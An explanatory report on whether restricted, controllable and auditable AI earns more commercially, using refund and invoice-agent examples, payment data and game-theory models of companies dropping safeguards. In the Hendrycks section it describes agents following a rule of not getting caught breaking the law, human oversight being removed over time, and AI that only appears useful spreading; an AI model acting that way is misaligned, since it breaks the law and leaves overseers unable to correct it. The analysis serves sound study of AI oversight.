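# Whether controllability and reliability make restricted AI more commercially valuable

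## What restricted AI is and how its commercial value can be measured

Restricted AI is AI deliberately limited in what it can do, what it will do, where it may act or who may use it. Some people argue that these limits raise a system's commercial value because companies pay for AI they can predict, check and stop. Others answer that a competitor selling a less restricted system will take the market.

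If the claim is true, competition rewards AI companies for at least some of their safety work. If the rebuttal is true, a company that limits its systems loses business to one that doesn't, so safety has to come from law or agreements among companies. People disagree partly because they use "safe", "reliable" and "controllable" for several different properties, and a customer can want one of these and resent another.

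### Reliability, controllability, auditability and restriction

An online retailer might handle refunds with an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a many-step task with little human input between steps. The agent reads a shopper's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the retailer owes a refund and, if so, sends it.

Reliability is how consistently an agent performs its tasks correctly across repeated runs and varied conditions. A single accuracy figure leaves out most of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, each scored between 0 and 1. To measure consistency, the tester runs every task several times and records the share of successful runs, p. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks.

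Two agents that are each right 90 percent of the time can score very differently. Suppose one of them fails at random on a tenth of its runs, whatever the refund. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. The other settles nine kinds of refund perfectly and always fails on the tenth kind, gift cards, which gives it a consistency of 1. The retailer can send gift cards to its staff and leave the rest to the agent, whereas random failures allow no such repair. (An agent that always fails at everything also scores 1, so the number means little without accuracy beside it.)

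The score for robustness to faults compares the agent's accuracy when a tool breaks with its accuracy under normal conditions. One score for predictability is the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. If this score is high, the retailer's staff need to check only the cases where the agent's confidence is low. To measure safety, the tester counts the tasks on which the agent broke no rules, and separately grades the worst violation on each of the other tasks. The grading matters because most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

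Controllability is how far the people responsible for a system can direct, limit, stop and correct it. For example, if the retailer's staff notice that the agent is paying out on forged receipts, controllability includes whether they can halt it and recover the money. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats something close to this as part of reliability, under the names governability and recoverability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. This report separates controllability from reliability because a buyer can have either without the other.

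An agent is auditable if someone can later establish what it did and why it was allowed to do it. For a $180 payment, this requires a log of the payment and a record of the rule or person that authorised it.

A restriction is a limit on the agent itself. For example, a retailer may forbid its agent from issuing refunds above $200 or sending payments to any card except the one the shopper used.

Reliability and controllability are different properties, and an agent can have either without the other. For example, an agent can be right 99 times in 100 but have no log or off switch. The properties also affect each other. If the retailer confines the agent to simple refunds, its success rate rises because it no longer handles the hard cases. So an executive who asks for more reliable AI is not necessarily asking for restricted AI, though a restriction may be one way to improve reliability.

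### Who holds the control, and whom it protects

Restrictions on AI differ in who controls them. A customer-held control is a permission, approval step, log or setting that the company buying the AI operates for its own purposes. A supplier-imposed limit is a refusal, filter, monitoring rule or ban on certain uses that the AI company sets and the customer cannot switch off.

Restrictions also differ in whom they protect. Some prevent losses to the buyer. Others prevent external harm, which is damage to people other than the buyer and seller. Neither the buyer nor the seller pays for this damage unless the law makes them. If the retailer is the buyer and the AI company is the seller, shoppers and the general public are outsiders. All four combinations exist.

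| | Protects the buyer | Protects outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer-held control** | The retailer requires a manager's approval for any refund above $200. | The retailer forbids the agent to talk shoppers out of refunds they are owed, although doing so would save it money. |
| **Supplier-imposed limit** | The AI company trains its model to ignore commands hidden in a shopper's message, such as an order to refund every purchase. | The AI company runs a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, and blocks help with biological weapons. |

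The retailer has an obvious reason to pay for the approval step. The misuse classifier does nothing for its refund business and may occasionally delay an innocent complaint about a pesticide. Evidence that companies buy approval steps and logs therefore does not show that they would pay for the classifier, or even tolerate it. Much of the argument over restricted AI makes this mistake or its reverse, which is to conclude from customers' irritation with a supplier's refusals that they dislike limits in general.

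A change in the law can change whom a restriction protects. If courts fine retailers whose agents mislead shoppers, the rule against talking shoppers out of refunds starts to protect the retailer as well. Some measures also protect one party but expose another to risk. For example, an AI company that stores customers' prompts can protect outsiders by searching them for signs of misuse, but the retailer's confidential data is then kept on someone else's servers. Zero data retention resolves this conflict in the buyer's favour. It is a contract term under which the AI company stores none of a customer's prompts or outputs after processing.

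### Two senses of "alignment tax"

The alignment tax is the usual name for the performance, money or time lost by making a system safe, compared with an otherwise similar unsafe system. The entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI safety, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe system and no system. According to the entry, the actual tax probably falls in between. The entry credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax, finding companies and governments willing to accept it and doing research that lowers it.

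Measuring the commercial value of restricted AI requires separating lost performance from lost profit. Lost performance is the gap between what the restricted and unrestricted systems can do on the same tasks, while lost profit is the gap between what the supplier would earn from each. The two can have opposite signs, since a restricted system could perform worse on those tasks but earn the supplier more.

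Suppose an unrestricted refund agent settles 95 of every 100 complaints, and ten retailers will buy it at $1,000 a month. A version with a spending cap and an approval step settles only 80 and passes the rest to staff, but fifteen retailers will buy it at the same price because their finance departments no longer object. The tax on performance is 15 complaints in 100. Monthly revenue rises from $10,000 to $15,000, so if costs are the same, the tax on profit is negative. Conversely, safety training might make the agent more accurate but reduce profit by delaying its release by six months, during which a rival signs up the retailers.

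"Negative alignment tax" means that making a system safer also makes it more capable or more commercially valuable. These are separate claims. Comparing a model's test scores before and after safety training tests only the claim about capability. Neither claim accounts for harm to third parties, so a restriction can be well worth having even if it reduces both the model's performance and its supplier's profit.

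### What buyers say and what they do

Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from observed preference, what they choose when they have to give something up for it. Surveys record stated preference. They are the easiest way to learn buyers' reasons, but respondents give up nothing when they state a preference, and their answers depend on how the questions are asked.

Wording can affect survey answers even when the question is factual. Until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and in November it changed this to "any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent, an increase that *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) attributes to the new wording. If wording can change answers about the past two weeks this much,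 answers about how much an executive values "trustworthy AI" deserve even more caution. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use because it looks efficient. They may feel the same pressure to say that safety comes first.

Payments are harder to fake, but they show preferences only among the products on sale. If every leading supplier runs a misuse classifier, payment records can't show how many firms would have bought the same model without the classifier.

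In a blind comparison, a person picks the better of two answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote each. This removes the influence of brand and price, and is useful for measuring things like how much users dislike a refusal. It is a poor test of customer-held controls, because the person cannot see an approval step, a log or a contract in the text.

The remaining kind of evidence is whether customers leave, stay or spend more after a supplier tightens or loosens a restriction. This evidence addresses the question most directly, but it depends on good data about who pays whom.

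### The Ramp AI Index

The payment data that appear most often in this debate come from Ramp, which provides American businesses with corporate cards and a bill-paying service. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 firms and counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it paid for an AI product or service. Software identifies these payments from merchant names and line items on receipts and invoices. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 56.8 percent of firms were adopters in October 2026. That month, 44.8 percent of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI.

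These firms are not typical. Ramp describes its customers as high-growth, tech-forward and larger than most American companies, though less than a tenth are software start-ups. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) conceded that critics could fairly suspect such firms of adopting AI sooner. The sample has since grown from about 30,000 businesses, so some changes in the index may reflect which firms joined. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, mistakenly reports the index as a share of "all businesses".

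Free tools and employees' personal accounts leave no company payment to record. The index also misses most AI that comes inside other software. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* says the index probably undercounts Google, because many firms get its Gemini models with their Google Workspace subscription. The index is therefore nearly useless for comparing Google with Anthropic.

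The index's worst weakness for this question is that it counts a payment of any size the same. A firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions, yet Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from this market. A supplier could therefore gain customers on the index while losing most of its income, or lose customers while its income grows. Kharazian has begun to doubt the adoption figure, writing in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that it mattered more when AI was new and one company dominated.

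Some firms pay more than one AI supplier, so Anthropic can gain share without OpenAI losing any. The October figures for the two suppliers add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. Earlier in the year, Kharazian (2026) reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent paid both, up from 8 percent a year before.

Ramp also publishes what firms spend on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill heavy users. This measure is closer to revenue, but it covers only firms that use a particular Ramp product, and Ramp says they are not representative of all AI spending on its platform. Ramp also revises its separate estimates of spending per employee after publishing them. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised the July estimate for the top 1 percent of firms from about $7,400 per employee per month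 to about $8,000. A month later, after adding more AI vendors to the count, Ramp raised it to $9,873.

Two surveys are usually cited alongside the index. The Census Bureau's survey is nationally representative and asks about the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of all firms, and 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees, used AI in the period ending May 3, 2026. Most American firms are very small, which lowers the average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) used the same survey a few months earlier and found a rate of 18 percent when every firm counted equally and 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

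The consultancy McKinsey reports the highest figure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly in at least one function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison of the three sources, adds that the respondents came from 97 countries and that 36 percent work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Twenty percent, 57 percent and nearly 90 percent can all be correct, since each describes a different population. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of American firms that use AI, but it does not track market share by supplier, so people arguing about Anthropic and its rivals keep returning to Ramp. None of the three figures shows which restrictions a firm was buying.

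### Confounding

If the more restricted of two models sells better, it may be because it is also more capable, cheaper, or equipped with a better coding tool. Economists call it confounding when a third factor varies with the one under study and the data alone cannot separate their effects.

Price changes alone can substantially shift companies' shares of spending. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, 2026, Anthropic's share of token spending in Ramp's sample rose from 51.3 to 60.5 percent, while its share of tokens rose by only 3.7 points. Over the same weeks, OpenAI's average price per million tokens fell by 42 percent and Anthropic's by 16 percent, so OpenAI's share of spending shrank largely because its prices fell more than Anthropic's.

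In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", respondents who credit AI with significant value and at least 5 percent of their organisation's operating profit. These organisations work to reduce more AI risks than others do. Their controls may have helped them profit from AI, but the survey cannot show this because the organisations also differ in other ways. They are more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI, and nearly three-quarters have redesigned their workflows around it, compared with a quarter of the rest. They also run more agents, and so have more risks to manage.

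A better design tracks the same product before and after its supplier changes a restriction, and compares customers the change affects with customers it doesn't. If spending falls by 12 percent among security firms that a new cyber filter obstructs, and by 2 percent among retailers it doesn't affect, the filter's estimated effect is a drop of 10 percentage points. This estimate holds only if nothing else affected the security firms in particular during those weeks, and AI companies often change models, prices and rules together. The choice of measure matters as much, because some measures miss large changes in use. If a security firm responds to the filter by moving nine-tenths of its work to a rival but keeps one subscription, the Ramp AI Index still counts it as a paying customer of both companies.

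## The case that bounded and auditable systems are worth more

The case for restricting AI starts with what its mistakes cost the companies that use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and overseeing AI. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger jobs from start to finish, but this makes the system harder for people to follow and correct. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting risks will discourage companies from giving up too much control.

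In Sixth Street's January 2026 podcast *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic's guardrails "drove demand" for its products. By her account, large companies chose its Claude models because of the guardrails, and competitors then had to offer similar ones, which she calls a "race to the top". In an interview at Stanford's business school, published in June (McDowell, 2026), she said that businesses are "risk averse" and that none of them wants a model that makes more things up.

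Amodei is an interested party, since Anthropic earns more if buyers believe her. Her account is also a second-hand report of what customers said, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the guardrails. In the same podcast, she credited Anthropic's success to having the strongest models for most of the past several years, especially for writing code. According to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, the company's focus on safety has also helped it win over big business, but the strength of its models may also have contributed.

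Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superhuman AI, argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by building only "Tool AI" (*Keep the Future Human*, 2023, current version March 2025, chapter *Engineering the future*). He asks that nobody build AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. Tool AI lacks at least one of these properties and stays under human control.

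### What a restriction is worth on one task

A short formula brings these claims together. Before the buyer pays the supplier, the value of having AI do a task is

V = b − c − pL

where b is the benefit of having the AI do the task, c is the cost of checking its work, p is the chance that it fails, and L is the loss the buyer bears when it does. The formula counts b on every task, so L has to include any benefit that a failed task doesn't deliver.

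Suppose the online retailer from the refund example also uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. An unrestricted agent can send any amount to any account. It saves $10 of staff time per invoice, and checking each invoice costs $1. It makes a bad payment on 1 invoice in 100, and each one costs the retailer $1,500. The agent's value per invoice is therefore $10 − $1 − (0.01 × $1,500), or −$6.

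A restricted agent can pay only suppliers already on the retailer's books, and it needs approval for anything above $500. It saves only $8 per invoice because it passes some invoices back to staff, and checking still costs $1. But it makes a bad payment on only 1 invoice in 1,000. Each bad payment costs $500, so the agent is worth 8 − 1 − (0.001 × 500), or $6.50, per invoice.

The retailer shouldn't use the unrestricted agent even if it is free, but it could pay up to $6.50 an invoice for the restricted one without losing money. This is the strongest form of the argument, because the restriction wins a customer who would otherwise have kept paying invoices by hand, rather than one who would have bought a less restricted rival. The argument holds even if the retailer doesn't care about safety for its own sake.

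The conclusion depends on the numbers, and the best evidence that narrower tasks have a lower p is only suggestive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with colleagues, tested 15 models released over about two years. One set of tasks simulated customer service, with fixed rules and limited tools. The other involved open-ended research using web pages, files and code. Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on open-ended research. The paper suggests that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but adds that the difference could come from the difficulty of the tests or how the researchers ran them.

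The customer-service tests also show that the invoice example involves a realistic kind of failure, since every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, so p is falling for some failures without new restrictions.

There is less evidence on b. Aguirre points out that many of the best systems for recognising speech, generating images or making scientific predictions are already narrow, and that scientists with good tools can make discoveries without an artificial scientist to replace them. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". These arguments concern what society would lose if everyone accepted limits. A company that was the only one to accept them could lose much more, because its rivals would keep the benefits it gave up.

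Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he also argues for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. His work supports the claim that restricted AI can be very useful, but it lends little support to the claim that the market will select it, because he does not rely on buyers to choose tools unprompted.

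### How errors add up over many steps

Restrictions could be worth more for AI agents than for chatbots, because an agent has many chances to go wrong in a single task. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability qⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Success rate at 99% per step | Success rate at 99.9% per step |
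|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do a task about ten times as long with the same success rate. On a 50-step task, raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the chance of failure from about 40 percent to 5 percent. If a failed task costs the buyer $200, the expected loss falls from $79 to about $10. A restriction that makes each step slightly more reliable can therefore be worthwhile even if it greatly reduces the agent's benefits elsewhere.

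These figures are calculated from assumptions that real agents don't meet, though. An agent can notice and repair a mistake, in which case the table is too pessimistic. Most of the 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, for example by having a request time out. They were less reliable when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. A misread instruction is harder to repair than a broken tool because the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong.

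Mistakes may also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose the agent never errs on nine-tenths of its tasks but gets only 90 percent of steps right on the remaining tenth. Its average is still 99 percent per step. Over 50 steps, it fails nearly all the hard tasks but completes about 90 percent of tasks overall, compared with 60 percent if its mistakes were spread evenly. As with the gift-card refunds, the retailer could then keep the hard tasks for its staff. In the tests, agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next, which suggests that real agents' mistakes are less neatly confined to particular tasks.

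One mistake can lead to others. If an agent records the wrong supplier at step 3, it may make every later payment to the wrong account. These payments don't change the chance of a flawless run, because the run was already flawed at step 3, but each one increases L. An approval step partway through helps even if it never prevents the first mistake, because it stops the mistakes that would follow.

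Independence can fail across tasks too. The retailer's agent might misread a new invoice format and make a thousand bad payments overnight. The average loss per invoice over several years could be the same as if the mistakes were spread out, but losing that much at once could bankrupt a small company. Because V is an average, it undervalues a spending cap for a buyer who fears a single ruinous loss. For a similar reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still score well.

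### Hidden quality and the value of logs

So far the retailer has known p and L. In practice it has a sales presentation and perhaps a trial, and a trial reveals little about rare failures. If failures are independent, an agent that fails on 1 invoice in 100 has a 37 percent chance of processing 100 invoices without a failure. The retailer would need to see about 300 invoices processed without a failure to rule out such an agent with 95 percent confidence.

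In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe how hidden quality affects a market. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a defective one, a "lemon", offer a price based on average quality. This price is too low for some owners of sound cars, so they stop selling. Average quality then falls, buyers lower their offers, and the market shrinks, even though many buyers would pay full price for a car they knew to be sound.

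The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose half the agents on sale are worth $6.50 per invoice to the retailer, the other half are worth −$6, and the retailer can't tell them apart. A randomly chosen agent is worth 25 cents on average, so the retailer won't pay more than that for any of them. If a good agent costs its supplier 50 cents per invoice to run, the supplier can't sell it at a profit. The agent's restrictions make it worth $6.50 to the retailer, but the supplier earns nothing from them because it can't prove that they work.

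Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point, which qualifies their confidence in markets. They write that markets often fail without regulation because consumers find it hard to assess the safety of products. Their examples of industries where companies competed by cutting corners on safety include steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation. Their remedies include inspections, certification and liability. They think the market for self-driving cars has rewarded safety, partly because people can easily trace a crash to the car. They think market pressure has done much less for safety in social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the products cause.

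Auditability can make AI more like the car in this respect. With a complete log, the retailer can count bad payments and establish whether the agent, a clerk or a forged invoice caused each one. A supplier could then promise to cover every loss that the log traces to its agent. In the example, this promise would cost the restricted agent's supplier an average of 50 cents per invoice and the unrestricted agent's supplier $15. A supplier that knew its agent was bad couldn't afford to make the promise, so buyers could use it to tell which agents were good.

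Aguirre similarly says that a guarantee should give a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way. For example, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Aguirre hopes that AI developers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as an off switch that always works, but he calls this "a very ambitious program". Until then, a buyer has to rely mostly on records of past performance.

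Logs also let a company delegate more. The retailer might start with a $500 limit and have a clerk check every payment. After several thousand payments with almost no failures, it could have the clerk check one payment in ten and raise the limit to $2,000. It would then spend less on checking and recover part of the benefit it gave up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt AI this way, granting a system power over consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones.

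Auditability and restriction are partly substitutes. An unrestricted agent can keep an excellent log, and its owner may decide after reviewing the log that tight limits are unnecessary.

Logs don't recover lost money. A retailer choosing its first agent also has no logs to consult, so it needs a certificate or other customers' records. Even with logs, it is harder to check whether an agent followed procedure if it does the same job differently every time. The 15 models tended to choose the same kinds of action on repeated runs but carried them out in a different order.

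### When the avoided loss is too small

If checking costs the same for both systems, the restricted one is worth more to the buyer only when

b₁ − b₂ < p₁L₁ − p₂L₂

where 1 marks the unrestricted system and 2 the restricted one. On the left is the benefit the buyer gives up, and on the right is the expected loss it avoids. The retailer gives up $2 to avoid $14.50. The restricted system also has to beat doing the work by hand, so V has to be above zero.

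The inequality fails when mistakes do little damage. If a bad payment cost $100 with either agent, the unrestricted one would be worth 10 − 1 − 1, or $8, and the restricted one only $6.90. Mistakes in a lot of office work are similarly minor. A clumsy product description takes a few minutes to edit, and a person usually reads it before it goes out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* attributes the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to human review of their output before it takes effect.

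It also fails when the unrestricted system is reliable enough, because a restriction can't prevent more loss than that system would cause. With the original loss of $1,500, the unrestricted agent becomes the better buy once it fails on fewer than 1 invoice in 600. Better models therefore reduce the value of a given restriction, unless companies respond by trusting them with larger sums, which raises L.

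Some restrictions cost too much to operate. If a clerk on $48 an hour spends ten minutes approving each invoice, checking costs $8 and uses up the restricted agent's entire benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor object to requiring human approval for every action for this reason. In most settings, they write, either the human ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer cheaper controls, such as giving an agent access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold. They claim that some controls cost much less than the failures they prevent, not that more control is always worth more.

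Safety concerns can also delay a customer's access to a new model. Amodei told her Stanford audience that safety and business had been fully in alignment "until pretty recently", but that a tension over time had appeared. Anthropic held back a new class of model because it feared people would use it for cyberattacks, and she acknowledged that customers wanted it anyway. A customer gets none of the new model's benefit while it waits. L includes only the losses that this customer bears, so it excludes harm to outsiders.

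Finally, a restriction can be valuable even if the supplier of a restricted model earns nothing from it. The retailer could buy the most capable unrestricted model and impose the payment limit and the list of approved suppliers itself. If this model saved $9 per invoice under the same limits, with the same failure rate, it would be worth $7.50, a dollar more than the agent with built-in limits. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in controls like these, outside the model. They say that training models to avoid harmful or biased answers has been important in selling them, but they consider refusals a weak defence against misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud.

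Competition can reduce what a supplier earns from guardrails, even those it developed itself. If rivals copied Anthropic's guardrails, as Amodei says they did, customers still benefit from the guardrails but can get them elsewhere, so they have no reason to pay Anthropic extra.

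## The case that less restricted competitors win

People who expect restricted AI to lose can accept that customers dislike errors. They argue that restrictions also inconvenience customers, for example by slowing answers or refusing requests, so a restriction lasts only until a rival sells a similar system without it. Even a company that wants to keep its safeguards may then have to drop them or lose its market.

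### Systems that act against systems that advise

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only advises people will lose to AI that acts for them. Gwern's "tool AI" is more limited than Aguirre's because it never acts on its own. It works out the best action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it, whereas an agent takes the action itself.

A person who has to approve every action limits the speed of the whole process. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step makes the total time depend more on the other steps. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If the human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm trade more than twice as fast.

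As AI improves, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed to make a decision. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the approval step makes the process 11 percent faster. If a better AI prepares the decision in one minute, removing that step doubles the speed.

The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

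Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can choose its data or run experiments can learn more from the same computing power. An agent can also do a tool's job by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when to hold back. In the formula V = b − c − pL, letting an AI act raises b and lowers c, but it can also raise p and L, because bad advice does no damage until someone follows it.

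Gwern predicts that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. The unrestricted invoice agent, which lost the retailer $6 per invoice, was considerably worse than doing the work by hand. Still, AI companies are developing agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this work to business sense and user demand.

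However, an agent that acts without approval can still have limits. A trading program might place thousands of orders a second but be barred from holding more than $1 million of any one company's shares. Under Amdahl's law, approval steps limit how much a faster agent can speed up the whole process, but a cap enforced by software adds almost no delay. Speed also matters little in many jobs. An invoice due in 30 days can wait for a clerk, so the approval step costs a retailer only the clerk's wages.

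### Selection for weaker constraints

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a broader argument that covers rules as well as approval steps. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three. Developers build different agents, they reuse the designs and data behind successful ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

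One argument is that agents with weaker constraints will spread because they have more options. An agent whose rule is not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent whose rule is never to break it can do, and can also break the law on the rare occasions when this is profitable. Its owner would therefore earn more, and competitors would copy the agent.

Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue and could also learn other games, but people can't see why it chooses a move. Hendrycks grants that companies have some economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. Developers did give up transparency for a method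 that worked far better, but this is weaker evidence that customers will leave one modern system for another that differs only in having fewer limits.

The lawbreaking agent's advantage also depends on who pays for the damage. Hendrycks's version of the looser rule lets the agent risk getting caught if the fines don't exceed the profits. If the fines do exceed the profits, the looser agent is worse for its owner. Selection favours the agents that buyers choose, and buyers could choose one with a spending cap if they bear the losses the cap prevents.

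Hendrycks's account of how oversight ends is harder to answer. People check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks to save money. The retailer that goes from checking every payment to checking one in ten is doing the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor see this gradual delegation as trust the system has earned, whereas Hendrycks sees it as a way for people to lose control. They disagree partly about how well a clean record predicts future behaviour. Even a long record is little evidence about rare disasters, and it can mislead, because an AI that only appears useful may spread as easily as one that is useful.

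### Why one company can't hold back alone

Competition can lead companies to drop a safeguard that all of them would prefer to keep. Suppose companies A and B split a market worth $200 million a year in profit, before the cost of safeguards. Each spends $20 million a year on the same safeguard. If only one drops it, that company's system becomes faster and refuses less, so it takes $30 million of profit from the other. But each system without the safeguard causes accidents that hurt the industry's reputation, which costs each company $25 million.

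| Annual profit, in millions | B keeps the safeguard | B drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A earns $80, B earns $80 | A earns $25, B earns $105 |
| **A drops the safeguard** | A earns $105, B earns $25 | A earns $50, B earns $50 |

A earns $25 million more by dropping its safeguard, whatever B does. Its profit rises from $80 million to $105 million if B keeps its safeguard, and from $25 million to $50 million if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both drop their safeguards and earn $50 million each, although they would have earned $80 million each by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The pressure is worse with more companies, because even if A and B could trust each other, customers could turn to a less restricted model such as xAI's Grok, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

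The $25 million gain is the $20 million saved plus the $30 million taken from the rival, minus $25 million in damage to the company's own reputation. If no customers switched, the company would lose $5 million by dropping the safeguard. The race therefore depends on buyers moving to the company without the safeguard. Buyers have reason to switch if the accidents hurt other people, or if they can see that one system is faster but not that it is more dangerous. If buyers bear the harm and can see the danger, they may move to the company that kept its safeguard. If that company gained $30 million of profit from its rival this way, the rival would be $35 million worse off for dropping its safeguard.

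The table doesn't include harm to outsiders. Suppose each system without the safeguard also does $40 million of damage to the public. The companies' profits stay the same, so both still drop the safeguard. If courts made each company pay for the damage its own system did, dropping the safeguard would leave it $15 million worse off whatever its rival did, so both would keep it.

### When markets reward safety

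Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe similar conditions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They write that markets reward safety if companies and buyers both know how safe a product is and buyers will pay more for a safer one. Companies with unsafe products then lose sales and reputation. Markets reward safety too little if buyers can't assess the risk, if companies misjudge their own products, or if the harm falls on third parties.

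Askell and colleagues expected AI to have all three problems. They add that a company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more. A company worth $10 billion is no more deterred by the prospect of losing $100 billion than by that of losing $10 billion.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they don't generally race to sell unsafe drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability, industry rules and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. This adds an important condition to the race argument, which is that competition erodes safety when companies can leave someone else to pay for accidents.

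Companies can also try to agree on safeguards. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a company that defects alone
- a larger loss when everyone defects

In the example, A gains by dropping its safeguard even if it is certain that B will keep its own, so confidence in B wouldn't be enough. Now suppose that regulators target any company that drops its safeguard alone, costing it $35 million. The profit from doing so falls from $105 million to $70 million, less than the $80 million from mutual restraint. A now does best by matching B, and should keep its safeguard if it thinks there is at least a 71 percent chance that B will too. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that defects risks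 later retaliation.

### A race to be first

In the table, a company either keeps its safeguard or drops it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each competitor choose how much safety to give up in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

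A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

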